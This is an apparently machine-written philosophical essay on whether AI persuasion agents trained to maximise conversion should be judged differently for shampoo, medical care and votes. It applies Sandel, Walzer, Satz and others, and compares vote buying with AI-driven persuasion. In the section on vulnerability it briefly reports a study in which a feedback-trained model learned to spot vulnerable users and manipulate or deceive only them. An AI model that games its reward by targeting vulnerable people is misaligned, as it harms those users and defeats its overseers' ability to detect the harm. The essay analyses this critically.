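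The same test works for persuasion. If the candidate's agent is a problem because it overpowers lonely or badly informed voters, then better information, clear labels and an equally good agent for the other side might solve the problem. A corruption argument has to show that something would still be wrong after all of those changes.

Sandel's main political example is the vote. He observes that nobody defends the outright sale of votes, but that it is hard to say how a bribe differs from a promise. In 1982 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Kentucky candidate who had promised to take a lower salary if elected, although state law forbade candidates to offer voters a financial inducement. The Court sided with the candidate and called personal benefit a "reputable basis" for a vote. Sandel asks why, if that is so, a voter may choose a candidate for a $500 tax cut but not for $500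 from a party boss.

Sandel considers three ways to distinguish promising voters a tax cut from buying their votes, and rejects them all. The first is that the tax cut comes from public funds, but that makes it worse, if anything. The second is that the candidate may break the promise, but voters can discount it accordingly, and it would be odd if being unreliable made an offer acceptable. The third is that the promise is public and open to all, but an open market in votes would be too. Sandel concludes that the ban on buying votes makes no sense if "citizens are consumers, and politics is economics by other means". It makes sense only on what he calls the republican view (unrelated to the American party), in which citizens govern themselves by deliberating about the common good and a vote expresses the judgement they reach.

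### Market and forum, consumer and citizen

Two other writers explain why a vote might differ from a purchase without relying on the idea of corruption. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster asks when it is right simply to add up what people want. It usually is for shopping, because the options differ mainly in how they affect the shopper. A voter chooses between options that affect everybody, so what the voter already wants is a weaker basis for the decision. Elster contrasts the market with a forum, in which citizens have to defend their demands to one another. A farmer who wants a subsidy can hardly argue in public that it would make him rich, so he has to offer reasons that others could accept. After doing this for long enough, he may come to believe them. Elster is cautious about this effect, since discussion can also produce conformity.

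The American philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a related distinction between what a person wants as a consumer and what the same person judges to be right as a citizen. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a valley in California where Disney planned a ski resort. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as wilderness and many would have gone there to ski, but almost all thought the government was wrong to approve the resort. Sagoff calls it a category mistake to measure such judgements by what people would pay, because we should respond to a judgement by examining the reasons for it.

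Both distinctions matter for R. An agent campaigning for the resort could talk about snow and cheap lift passes, or about whether the country has enough wilderness. R rewards whichever approach wins more signatures, and the petition experiments suggest that that approach would not be the kind of discussion Elster and Sagoff want.

### From buying votes to winning them

The argument against using R for votes can now run as follows:

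1. A society is right to forbid people to buy votes.
2. The point of the ban is to stop people from turning money into political power.
3. An agent trained on R turns a client's money into votes at a predictable rate.
4. The agent therefore does what the ban exists to stop, so anyone who supports the ban has the same reason to reject R for votes.

The claim that an agent turns money into votes at a predictable rate can be made precise. Suppose that the campaign pays C for conversations with n voters. Let R be the share who then vote for the candidate, and R₀ the share who would have done so anyway. The price of each extra vote is

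p = C / (n(R − R₀))

Suppose the campaign pays £1,000 for 1,000 conversations. If R is 0.07 and R₀ is 0.05, it gains 20 votes at £50 each. These figures are invented, because no one has yet measured what a vote won by an AI agent costs. The cost per vote would be hard to predict, since a rival's agent could cancel out some of the gain and persuasion wears off.

The secret ballot prevents a buyer from checking whether a bribed person voted as agreed. It also hides each aᵢ from the developer, who would have to train the agent on what people say they will do. Surveys could still give the campaign a rough price per vote, which is enough for the argument.

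The more serious doubt is whether the ban exists for the reason given in the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts exchange at the core of the concept of a market, and there is no exchange between the agent and the voter. Agmon's paper separates several things that philosophers call "the market", and the table applies three of them to votes. Agmon's fourth category, privatization, concerns who provides a public service and has little bearing on this case.

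| What people object to | In the sale of a vote | In persuasion by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation: passing the good to someone else | The buyer decides how to use the vote, which would be wrong even if the voter gave it away | Absent, because the voter still decides |
| Commodification: trading the good for something | The voter takes cash for the vote | No trade with the voter, although the client pays the developer for votes |
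| Marketization: trading the good under prices and competition | Rich buyers collect more votes | Present if richer campaigns can buy more or better conversations |

Anyone who objects to vote buying because the voter hands over control of the vote should not extend that objection to persuasion. A voter who talks to the agent still controls the vote and can ignore everything the agent said.

An objection to marketization applies more easily here. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* calls its best-known form the plutocracy objection. The rich can better afford to buy votes and the poor have more reason to sell them, so a vote market would give people unequal chances of political influence. Listening to an agent earns voters nothing, so the poor have no greater financial reason to do it than the rich, but a richer campaign could still pay for more conversations. If conversations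 cost a few pence, though, a small party could afford as many as a large one, and cheap agents might even reduce the advantage of money. In any case, the objection is about who can afford the agent, so a public body could meet it by giving every candidate the same agent, trained on the same R.

Commodification is the hardest to assess. Agmon quotes Anderson's remark that people can treat a good as a commodity without trading it. A campaign that pays a developer for each extra vote seems to do this, since votes then have a price even though no voter receives it. Agmon names commensurability as one of the usual worries about commodification, meaning that a single unit comes to measure goods that have no common measure. R is such a unit, so a firm with all three clients could compare the cost of a bottle sold, an injection booked and a vote won, and send its agent wherever the return was highest.

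However, campaigns have always counted votes, and so do elections, where officials ignore why people voted as they did. A defender of R can fairly ask why the agent should consider voters' reasons when officials don't. The best reply is that officials ignore those reasons because they have no right to judge them, so any scrutiny of reasons has to happen in the discussion before the vote, which the agent is part of.

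### How this differs from ordinary campaigning

Campaigns have long spent money to win votes. In *Get Out the Vote*, the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber compare canvassing, telephone calls and mail by what each extra vote costs. American law also tolerates this more than the second premise suggests. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, could justify limits on campaign money. Burke's *The Concept of Corruption in Campaign Finance Law* explains that the Court rejected equal influence over elections as a justification. The judges use "corruption" to mean something close to bribing politicians, which is much narrower than Sandel's sense.

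Anyone who accepts the argument as it stands must also condemn television advertising and paid canvassers. Some people will willingly do so. Sandel thinks campaign finance is a less fundamental problem than candidates competing by appealing to voters' self-interest. Most people do not go that far, so they need to show how the agent differs from an ordinary campaign.

One possible difference is that an AI agent can replace volunteers. A candidate whose supporters knock on doors turns political support into votes, which Walzer could regard as a fair use of a political good within its own sphere. With an agent, a candidate who has money but no supporters can reach just as many people. But television also makes this possible, and the candidate can hire canvassers too. Canvassers, though, still have some freedom to refuse to say things they find shameful.

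Privacy is a better candidate. Rivals and journalists can see a poster or a broadcast and answer it. An agent can hold a thousand conversations that no one else sees, and promise low taxes in one and higher spending in the next. Elster's forum depends on speakers having to give reasons in front of people with other interests, and private conversations remove that pressure. Direct mail and doorstep canvassing are also partly private, so the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one when an agent adapts to every reply. Publishing what the agent says would reduce the problem without changing R.

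The argument that extends objections about exchange to influence therefore fails as a general claim. It either implies that most campaigning is wrong or relies on differences of degree that disclosure and spending rules could address. A narrower version avoids these problems. On the views of Sandel, Elster and Sagoff, a vote is valuable partly because it expresses the voter's judgement. R counts votes however the agent wins them, so a client and a developer who choose it treat that judgement as irrelevant. This is close to what Anderson means by valuing something in the wrong way. The objection is to the objective rather than to persuasion itself, so it would not apply to an agent that campaigned for the candidate under an objective that took account of how voters made up their minds.

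### Shampoo, medical care and votes

Shampoo is the easy case because it is a commodity, its effects fall mostly on the person who uses it, and nobody thinks a shopper owes the public a reason for preferring one brand. None of these theories gives a developer grounds to replace R for the shampoo firm, although the firm still has the ordinary duties not to lie to its customers or harm them.

When an agent gives advice, however, its role matters more than the domain. Sandel complains that American bookshops now sell publishers the window space they once filled with books that someone in the shop thought worth reading. His complaint is about the bookseller's judgement, which customers thought the window showed. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues instructed to push sponsored books were in much the same position, since readers had come to them for help in choosing. A general assistant that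 takes money to recommend a shampoo may likewise corrupt its own advice, whereas the shampoo firm's own agent does not, because everyone knows it is selling shampoo.

Medical care is different again. Walzer thinks that need should determine who gets it, but a health department that urges parents to vaccinate their children is spending public money to bring people care they need, not letting anyone buy a place in the queue. The argument about turning money into power barely applies to this case.

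The principle of need does raise a problem with R. R counts a booking as a success even when the parent's daughter has a medical reason to avoid the vaccine, and it gives no extra credit for reaching the children most at risk. These errors are small for the health department, because most of the parents it contacts have a child who would benefit, but much larger for a private clinic that wants to sell body scans to healthy people. Both clients work in health and could train an agent on the share of people who book, but only the clinic's agent would regularly be rewarded for selling people care they do not need. A rule for the whole domain would have to distinguish between these two clients, which R cannot do.

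Trappenburg (2025) points out in *Defending the Medical Sphere* that doctors used not to advertise their services, which was a norm about persuasion itself. Walzer writes mostly about who should get which goods, but Trappenburg concludes that a sphere involves more than distribution. The norm helps the argument about AI because it shows that a sphere can have its own standards for how its members may seek customers, even when no forbidden good is being sold.

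The theories agree most closely about votes. Walzer puts political power on his list, Anderson expects citizens to use voice, and Sandel, Elster and Sagoff all distinguish a citizen's judgement from a consumer's wants. Together they give a developer a reason to replace R in elections even if R does no more measurable harm there than elsewhere. They give little reason to refuse candidates altogether. Sandel warns that banning even a morally objectionable sale may do more harm than it prevents.

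This argument will not persuade people who reject the republican view of citizenship. If voters are entitled to pursue their own interests at the polls, as the Supreme Court assumed in the Kentucky case, a vote is much more like a purchase. R would then be wrong for elections only where it led to deception or harm, as it would be for purchases.

### When people disagree about what a good means

Dworkin's main objection was that members of a society often do not share the meanings Walzer relies on. This would defeat Walzer's argument if it were right. In *Local Justice*, published in the London Review of Books, T. M. Scanlon says the thesis of Walzer's book is that social meanings are the only relevant standards for judging whether a distribution within a society is just.

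In July 1983, The New York Review of Books printed a reply from Walzer and an answer from Dworkin. Walzer distinguished disagreement between cultures from disagreement within one. Americans who disagree about affirmative action, he wrote, still agree that jobs have something to do with talent, so their quarrel "displays rather than denies the existence of shared meanings". He argued that they are interpreting a common tradition and that some interpretations are better than others. His model was Dworkin's own account of how judges decide hard cases by looking for the principles that underlie past decisions. On medical care, he argued that Americans had already decided to pay for some people's treatment out of common funds, and that the meaning they give to medicine requires them to do the same for others in need.

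Dworkin answered that the American record supports at least three readings. Medicine may belong to the market, with a few mistaken exceptions; it may belong to the sphere of need, with lapses in favour of the rich; or the existing mixture may be exactly what justice requires. He concluded that "the tradition runs out where the dispute begins". His imaginary judge chooses the reading that comes closest to abstract justice. Walzer cannot do that, because he denies that there is a standard of justice beyond a society's own understandings.

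This is a serious problem for the argument about AI. Everyone in the tradition condemns buying votes, so Walzer's method works well there. But the tradition is as mixed on paid persuasion as it is on medicine. Americans ban bribery but allow campaigns to spend enormous sums. This could mean that money should not buy political power and campaign spending is a lapse, or that only an explicit trade is wrong. The tradition therefore doesn't settle whether the objection to buying votes extends to winning them through paid persuasion.

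Meanings also change. Walzer accepts this and says the boundaries of a sphere can move. According to Trappenburg, the principle that care should follow need survived the spread of markets from the 1980s to the early 2000s, while the norm against advertising by doctors did not. A norm against optimised persuasion in elections could also disappear. If campaigns adopt agents that optimise persuasion and voters get used to them, an objection that rests only on convention will weaken. Sandel sees this danger in any appeal to prevailing meanings. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, likewise thinks people should question the meanings of goods, and he rejects Walzer's way of sorting goods by whether money can buy them.

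Sandel proposes instead to start from an account of what a practice is for, test it against particular cases, and revise either the account or the verdicts when they conflict. This suits a developer better than a search for consensus. The developer can state openly that a vote should express the voter's own judgement, then check whether that principle leads to sensible verdicts on posters, canvassers and tax promises. But the principle is then a contestable political view, and the developer has to defend it to people who see democracy differently.

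Developers who work in many countries also face disagreement between cultures. For societies divided in this way, Walzer recommends a negotiated political settlement and says an imposed one would be unjust. A company that wrote a single account of citizenship into its agents everywhere would be open to that criticism, but so would one that trained them all on R.

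## Score the domain by vulnerability and harm

People who agree that nobody should buy votes may still disagree about paid persuasion, so shared meanings don't give a developer a clear answer there. Debra Satz offers a test that needs less agreement. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she asks why people object to markets in kidneys, child labour and toxic waste but not to markets in apples. In the chapter *Noxious Markets*, she argues that the nature of the goods explains little of this, and that more depends on the condition of the people who trade and on what the trade does to them and to others.

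### Satz's four parameters

Satz judges a market on four parameters: weak agency, vulnerability, harm to individuals and harm to society.

Agency is weak when people do not understand a trade or when someone else makes it for them. The usual defence of a trade is that both sides chose it, but that defence is weaker if one of them could not have known what they were choosing. Satz's example is a woman who has never been pregnant and agrees to bear a child for someone else. Parents who send a child out to work are bargaining on the child's behalf, and the child may gain nothing. Satz thinks weak agency can be objectionable even without serious harm. Her examples include products aimed at young children, products sold by deception, and political information that omits relevant views on a pressing issue.

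People's vulnerability depends on how easily they can refuse an offer. A desperately poor person may gain from selling something far below its value, even though nobody with a decent alternative would accept that price. Buyers are also vulnerable when they urgently need something that few suppliers can provide.

Satz counts harm to individuals only if it is extreme, because ordinary price changes hurt people all the time. Satz starts with destitution, then extends the idea using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between welfare and agency interests. Welfare interests concern how well a person's life goes, and agency interests concern the person's part in decisions about it. A market does extreme harm if it leaves someone below a basic minimum of either.

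Hicks (2013) points out in *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* that by "harm to society" Satz means harm to relations among individuals, not to some larger entity. A market causes this harm when it undermines people's ability to deal with one another as equals, without begging or pushing others around.

A market can be noxious because it scores very high on one parameter or high on several. For instance, many people abhor the trade in diamonds that pay for civil wars. Satz attributes this to the deaths and the weak agency of the people the wars affect, not to the social meaning of diamonds.

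### Why equal standing matters more than the meaning of goods

The four parameters reflect a concern with people's standing as equals. Satz would limit a market because it leaves some people unable to make claims on others, whereas Walzer and Anderson would limit it because of what the good means or how people ought to value it.

In Satz's view, a democracy has reason to guarantee schooling itself, because people who never had an adequate education cannot vote or serve on a jury competently, and giving them money later does not make up for it. This reason holds whatever citizens think education means, and Satz does not think that selling lessons corrupts education.

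Satz also asks what would be wrong with selling places in a ship's lifeboats if every passenger were well informed and could afford one. She answers that employers could still make their staff travel without a place, and that in a disaster some passengers would have to push others out of the boats. Better information and more money would solve weak agency and poverty, but would not prevent either of these harms.

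She gives two reasons for banning the sale of votes: the plutocracy objection and the republican view that a vote should follow from deliberation. Under either one, she would regulate the markets that produce and distribute political information rather than ban them. The candidate's persuasion agent is much closer to those markets than to the sale of votes.

Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, largely sets aside agency and bargaining power to focus on democracy. She argues that a vote market would be objectionable even if all traders were well informed, equally powerful and better off by their own standards. Her reasons are that it would distort the norm of one person, one vote, and that voters do not fully own their votes as individuals. She says markets in news and media need special attention, as do those that govern political rights.

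This theory still relies somewhat on convention. Satz accepts that custom partly determines which inequalities offend people, as when someone tries to buy a place at the front of a cinema queue. Some people will also reject her demanding idea of equal citizenship. Even so, a developer needs less agreement to use her parameters than to use Walzer's spheres, because people who disagree about what medicine means can still agree that a frightened patient is easy to exploit.

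### A procedure for AI influence

The argument from vote buying is hard to apply to an agent that argues with voters, because the agent does not trade with them. Satz's parameters are easier to apply to persuasion, since people can be ill-informed, desperate or harmed whether or not they exchange anything.

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) applied the four parameters to services such as Facebook and YouTube, which people use in exchange for their attention, and scored this market high on all of them. They cited damage to mental health, political polarisation, apps that use unpredictable rewards to form habits, and the social or professional disadvantages of staying away. Some of their evidence on mental health is only correlational. They also noted that social media may benefit older adults, which suggests that a score should apply to a particular audience rather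 than a whole technology.

A developer can start by describing the client, the audience, the action that the client wants and the way the agent earns its reward. A label such as "health" is too vague for this purpose. The developer then answers four questions:

1. **Weak agency:** Can these people check what the agent tells them, and do they know who is paying for it? Are they deciding for someone else?
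2. **Vulnerability:** What would they lose by ending the conversation?
3. **Harm to individuals:** If the agent persuades someone for whom the action is a mistake, how bad could the result be, and can the person undo it?
4. **Harm to society:** If every client used such an agent, would some people lose the ability to take part in society or politics as equals?

The question about society concerns widespread use because Satz says to judge general practices, not single acts. One poor family may be better off if its child works, but if every poor family does the same, adult wages fall and it becomes almost impossible for any of them to keep a child out of work.

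The question about agency matters even if the product is harmless. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which a manipulator does by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which follows if the person then acts against their own interests. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails.

The developer should score the domain by the most vulnerable people in its audience, because an agent trained on R may learn to target them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a model trained on approval from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom would approve of responses they should have rejected. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and acted harmfully only with them.

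An average such as R can hide this. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 buy a product, including one of the 20 who are desperate. If the agent finds a pitch that gets 16 of those 20 to buy, sales rise from 50 to 65 and R rises from 0.050 to 0.065. The client sees a 30% increase in sales, although nothing has changed for the other 980 people.

### Five cases

The table applies the four questions to five cases. In the first four, the developer trains an agent on R with no further limits. In the last, the agent offers people money to stay home on election day. "High" means a serious concern.

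| Case | Weak agency | Vulnerability | Harm to individuals | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo advertising | Low: buyers can judge the product by using it | Low: they lose nothing by ignoring it | Low: usually the price of a bottle | Low |
| A supplement sold to a frightened patient | High: the patient cannot judge the medical claims | High: the patient is afraid of dying | High: the patient may give up effective treatment | Low: little direct effect on equal standing |
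| A vaccine campaign | Medium: parents decide for their children and can rarely check the science | Low: they can decline or ask a doctor | Low: serious side effects are rare | Low: vaccination often protects others too |
| Tailored persuasion of voters | Medium: voters cannot see what the agent tells others, but can consult other sources | Low: they can end the chat | Low: one vote rarely changes the voter's own life | High: richer campaigns may gain influence that nobody else can see or answer |
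| Paying people not to vote | Low: they know what they are giving up | High: the offer appeals most to people who need money | Low: they lose one vote and gain some cash | High: the poor lose political power |

The scores for the frightened patient have the most evidence. Sunzi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *At least i am doing something*, interviewed 25 people in China who took supplements during or soon after cancer treatment. Many said supplements gave them hope and a sense of control. One man with advanced lung cancer took a mushroom extract without knowing whether it worked, because it made him feel he was still fighting. Patients found contradictory claims online and could not tell which were true, and their doctors offered little advice.

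Sellers already use AI to reach people in this position. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages that publish AI-made health content and promote supplements and guides. Together they have more than 81.5 million followers. One of their claims was that "fruit can starve cancer".

The possible harm is severe. Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, studied the records of about 2.16 million American women. Of those who had only conventional treatment, 85.4% were alive after five years, compared with 60.1% of the 273 who used only alternative medicine. After adjustment for age, cancer stage and other differences, the death rate was 3.67 times as high in the alternative group as in the conventional group,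 and 3.53 times as high among women who had no treatment. This suggests that most of the danger comes from going without conventional treatment rather than from the remedies.

This evidence is limited because women who refuse conventional treatment may differ in ways the records do not capture, and because alternative medicine includes much more than supplements. The patients Sunzi and colleagues interviewed mostly took supplements alongside their treatment. In the American records, women who combined alternative and conventional treatment had a death rate 1.45 times as high as those who had only conventional treatment, but they also had radiotherapy less often. The high score for individual harm therefore applies mainly to an agent that presents a supplement as a substitute for treatment. Under R, the agent has no reason to avoid doing so if it sells more supplements.

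The high score for tailored persuasion depends more on argument than on measurement. Experiments have shown that AI can shift political views, but they haven't shown that it has made citizens less equal. The score would fall if every candidate had an equally good agent and published what it said.

Of the two political cases, only paying people not to vote involves a trade with the voter. Satz does not discuss it, but her reasons for banning the sale of votes mostly apply. Paying an opponent's supporter to stay home changes the margin by one vote, while buying that person's vote would change it by two. But paying for abstention is easier to enforce, because the secret ballot hides how people voted, while a buyer can check whether they voted wherever turnout records are public.

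The supplement case scores worse than tailored persuasion on three of the four parameters, although one belongs to consumer trade and the other to politics. The supplement and the vaccine both belong to health, yet they have little in common on these parameters. Satz's examples don't follow the usual labels either. She thinks markets in credit or housing could become more objectionable than markets in sex.

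The labels are a poor guide to three of the parameters, but they are more useful for the fourth, harm to society, which is high only in the two political cases. A developer could reasonably assume a high score for harm to society in anything to do with elections, then look for reasons to lower it. For example, an agent that only tells people where to vote would not deserve a high score.

### Weights and thresholds

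Satz does not say how to weigh the parameters against one another or how high a score has to be before a market becomes noxious. She accepts that reasonable people will disagree about both. This affects the ranking of the five cases. Count low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, and give harm to society a weight of w while each of the other parameters has a weight of 1. The totals are then:

- Supplement: 2 + 2 + 2 + 0w = 6
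- Tailored persuasion: 1 + 0 + 0 + 2w = 1 + 2w
- Paying people not to vote: 0 + 2 + 0 + 2w = 2 + 2w

With equal weights, the supplement is the worst case, scoring 6 against 4 for paid abstention and 3 for tailored persuasion. Paid abstention scores worse than the supplement if w is greater than 2, and tailored persuasion does if w is greater than 2.5. Someone who shares the priorities of Satz's 2023 essay might well choose such a weight. If one high score is enough for concern, all three cases qualify and the totals do not matter. Keeping the four scores and the reasons for them is better than publishing a single number, which would hide this disagreement.

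The parameters leave a lot of room for judgement, as Satz's writing on private schools shows. In 2010 she wrote that a public right to education was compatible in theory with private schools, but in 2023 she acknowledged that her argument suggested banning them, because they deepen class divisions.

Another weakness is that the parameters count only harms. The vaccine campaign scores slightly worse than the shampoo because parents decide for their children, and it gets no credit for preventing cancer. The scores can show a developer where to be careful, but not which kinds of influence are worth having.

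### Comparing a ban with the best alternative

A high score does not show that a ban would help, because it doesn't measure what would happen under the ban. Semrau (2017), in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, argues that philosophers on both sides judge a market by its transactions when they should also ask what would happen without it. Closing a market is justified only if the best available result without it would be better, by the critic's own standard, than the result of leaving it open.

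Semrau illustrates this with an imaginary market in short-range weapons. Every sale may be objectionable, but if the weapons replace guns that injure more bystanders, closing the market makes things worse. Conversely, a market whose transactions all seem innocent may leave everyone worse off. Regulation, like prohibition, has to be judged by its overall effects, because a rule that fixes problems in one market can do damage elsewhere.

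Semrau's real-world example is the sale of kidneys. Researchers in Chennai, India, found that most sellers regretted the sale, were worse off in health and work, and were no better off financially. Semrau replies that this doesn't show a ban would protect them, because desperate people may turn to something worse, such as dangerous work. He admits that nobody knows what would-be sellers would do if they couldn't sell.

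Satz had already accepted much of this. In *Noxious Markets*, she warns that banning a market may be worse by the same values that make the market objectionable, and that the right policy depends on the likely alternative. Semrau objects that she stops before making the comparison, so nobody can use her theory to decide what to do. His criticism is fair, but the comparison he demands is hard to make when nobody knows what the alternative would be. His demand also suits legislators better than developers, because a legislator who bans a practice to protect people needs reason to think the ban will protect them, while a developer can refuse to exploit a frightened patient without first proving that fewer patients will be exploited.

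Satz often prefers regulation, and her remedy depends on the parameter. People who lack information may need more of it, while vulnerable people may need money or another source of supply. She reserves outright bans mainly for markets that are incompatible with equal standing. Castro and Pham likewise recommend warning labels for social media, modelled on cigarette labels, even though they scored it high on every parameter. But labels are a doubtful remedy for AI persuasion, because labels and a warning made no significant difference in the bookshop experiment.

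The comparison supports stopping the agent from selling supplements to the frightened patient, but not from discussing them. If it refused to discuss them, the patient would be left with doctors who don't mention them and Facebook pages like those that Maldita.es found. It would be better for the agent to earn nothing from a sale, explain what is known about a supplement and urge the patient to tell the oncologist about it. Sunzi and colleagues recommend that clinicians give this kind of guidance. They note that high doses of some vitamins may make chemotherapy or radiotherapy less effective, so an honest conversation could prevent harm.

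Paying people not to vote is easier to judge than tailored persuasion because the alternative is an election without the payments. A government that wants to help poor citizens can give them money without asking them not to vote. If developers refused to build agents that tailor persuasion, campaigns would still have television, canvassers and less scrupulous suppliers. The best alternative might be an agent with a different objective, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of agent in a real election.

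## Weigh the case for one standard everywhere

Some people would reject the idea of special domains. They think persuasion is wrong when it involves lying, cheating or breaking the law, and equally wrong whether the client sells shampoo or is running for office. If they are right, a developer can stop scoring domains and train every agent on R under one set of limits. Their case draws on the philosophical defence of markets, a recent argument about AI alignment, and practical worries about special rules for politics.

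### If you may do it for free

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend the boldest version of the idea for markets in *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free* (2017). They argue that whatever people may do for free, they may do for money. They accept "incidental limits". For example, someone who has promised to give away a guitar may not sell it, because that would break the promise, not because selling guitars is wrong. They presume that a voluntary trade that benefits both sides is permissible until someone finds a good reason against it.

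The slogan seems to permit the candidate's AI agent. A volunteer may spend an evening persuading neighbours to vote for the candidate, so a canvasser may do it for wages, and a developer may charge for an agent that does it.

Brennan and Jaworski mainly argue against what they call semiotic objections, which condemn a sale for the message it sends. Brennan describes three forms in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Critics may say that a sale shows the traders see the good as merely useful, that it communicates disrespect whatever the traders think, or that money makes a relationship impersonal. He and Jaworski answer all three by arguing that the meaning of a sale is a convention, like the meaning of a word, and that people should judge conventions by their effects. On their view, if a market in kidneys would save many lives without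 exploiting anyone, a society that considers it disrespectful to the body should change its view.

This answer works against the complaint that it is insulting to count votes as a shop counts bottles. Voters never see the reward formula, and people who dislike it could get used to it. But the answer does not address the complaint that an agent trained on R will bypass voters' judgement whenever that wins more votes, because that complaint is about what the agent does to people. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, makes a similar distinction. He grants that market symbols vary between cultures and matter less than the benefits of markets, but argues that many expressive objections are really about wrong attitudes. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* adds that a message can cause or involve a further wrong, and that the objections philosophers actually make are of this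 kind.

In *Markets with Limits*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues that the whole debate is misdirected because Brennan and Jaworski attack a position almost nobody holds, that people may give certain goods away but must never sell them. In *Satz and Semiotics* (2020), he adds that they wrongly attribute a semiotic objection to Satz. He has a good case about Satz, since her four parameters concern what happens to people, not what a sale communicates. Michael Munger, who reviewed Taylor's book for the Independent Institute, sees some merit in the criticism but still considers Brennan and Jaworski's simplification a useful answer to moralising about markets.

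The careful version of the thesis in Brennan and Jaworski's *If you can do it for free* (2021) is more modest than the slogan. It holds that if people may give something away, some realistic market structure makes selling it permissible. The right structure for selling persuasion to a candidate could therefore differ from the right one for selling it to a shampoo firm. Rewarding an agent with R is only one possible structure, and the thesis does not imply that it is acceptable in every domain.

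### A market in votes

The slogan covers only things that people may do for free. Votes may not be the exception they appear to be, because on the alienation objection that Agmon describes, citizens may not give their votes away either. Christopher Freiman goes further than the slogan requires and argues that the law should let citizens sell their votes.

In *Vote Markets*, a summary of his paper on the same blog, Freiman gives four reasons to let people sell their votes. A sale benefits both the buyer and the seller. Citizens are already allowed to vote selfishly or foolishly, so it is odd to stop them from selling. A market would also reflect how strongly people care: if 51% of voters barely prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other, the 49% could buy enough votes to win. Finally, like Sandel, he finds it hard to distinguish buying votes from promising voters benefits.

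Freiman answers the plutocracy objection by saying that the state could limit spending on votes, as it can limit campaign spending. He answers the republican objection, that votes should serve the common good, by arguing that the same reasoning would bar uninformed citizens from voting. He admits his case is not conclusive and that good evidence of bad election results might justify a ban.

His reply to the republican objection is strong against a rule for voters but weaker against a rule for agents, because changing an agent's objective takes away nobody's vote. Voters can still be as careless as they like, since the rule restricts only what a company trains its system to do.

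Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, argue that restrictions cannot both protect the poor and preserve the benefits that Freiman expects. They test a scheme that Taylor devised, although he does not favour vote markets himself. He imagines 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 and 10 rich people with $100 million. Vote prices are proportional to wealth, at $1, $50 and $10,000. Buyers must take votes from each class in proportion to its size, so the smallest package costs

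3 × $1 + 6 × $50 + 1 × $10,000 = $10,303

No poor person can afford a package. One rich person could buy all 100 votes for $103,030, or about 0.1% of that person's wealth.

Taylor therefore also requires at least two competing buyers with equal budgets. Archer and colleagues reply that both buyers might be parties of the rich. Including every party and capping donations would solve this, but little of the benefit would remain. Fixed prices reveal little about how strongly people care, and parties would pay for votes they would have won anyway. If the state funded the parties, taxpayers would pay for the votes.

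Even if equally good persuasion agents cancelled out each campaign's advantage, voters could still benefit from hearing the arguments on both sides, a benefit that vote buying doesn't offer.

Vote buying also differs from persuasion in a way that helps the case for one standard. In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen imagines three campers who must vote on whether to make fishing rods or bows. Two prefer rods, but the third pays one of them to vote for bows, and bows win. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the outvoted camper has no duty to accept the result, because the seller's vote did not reflect the seller's view of what the group should do. A voter convinced by an agent does vote according to their own view of what the group should do. It is therefore consistent to ban vote buying and treat political persuasion like any other advertising.

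### One floor for every domain

For AI, the closest counterpart to this position is *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* by Kazeev and Phan (2026). They argue that developers should stop training AI to match the preferences of a population and should commit to a "floor" instead. Competence is the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how a system may pursue it. They write about differences between cultures, not domains. Their floor would, for instance, stop an assistant from helping with bribery even where bribery is common. But the argument extends easily to domains, with R as the measure of competence:

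maximise R, using only conduct that is accurate, honest and lawful

A constraint against lying applies however many votes a lie would win. If the developer instead used a penalty, maximising R − λF, where F is the share of false statements and λ is a fixed weight, the agent could still gain by lying whenever a lie won enough votes. Under the constraint, the agent declines any job it can't do by permitted conduct.

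Under this approach, the developer doesn't have to decide what a vote means or whether a conversation about vaccine mandates counts as health or politics. Each part of the floor can also be tested by something other than popularity. For example, Kazeev and Phan would check accuracy against the facts and honesty against the system's own estimate of what is true. The floor would rule out many of the faults that experiments and investigations have found, such as invented product details and the claim that fruit can starve cancer.

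However, a floor does not determine what the objective should be. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure competence, and they treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values. The candidate wants votes, while the voter may want help deciding, so competence means R when the candidate is the user and something much closer to a distinct objective when the voter is.

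Requiring lawful conduct also reintroduces differences between domains, because the law permits different conduct in each. For example, a shampoo firm may offer customers a discount, but a candidate may not offer voters cash.

In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the economist Ronald Coase (1974) argued for one approach to all markets. He criticised people who trust governments to regulate goods but not ideas, and saw no fundamental difference between the two markets, since sellers in both have reasons to deceive, buyers lack information, and regulators are equally fallible. But he wrote that the same considerations carry different weight in different markets, so soap and books may need different laws. He also thought that the usual economic reasons for intervention were stronger for ideas than for goods. His argument therefore supports judging all domains in the same way,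 but not using one objective for all of them.

### A campaign that never lies

A good test of the floor is a campaign that sends each group of voters a true but one-sided message. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out "strategically incomplete" statements made to win approval, but they let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial. A strict reading of the floor would forbid much of advertising, while the lenient reading, which they say is how leading assistants now work, would allow the campaign.

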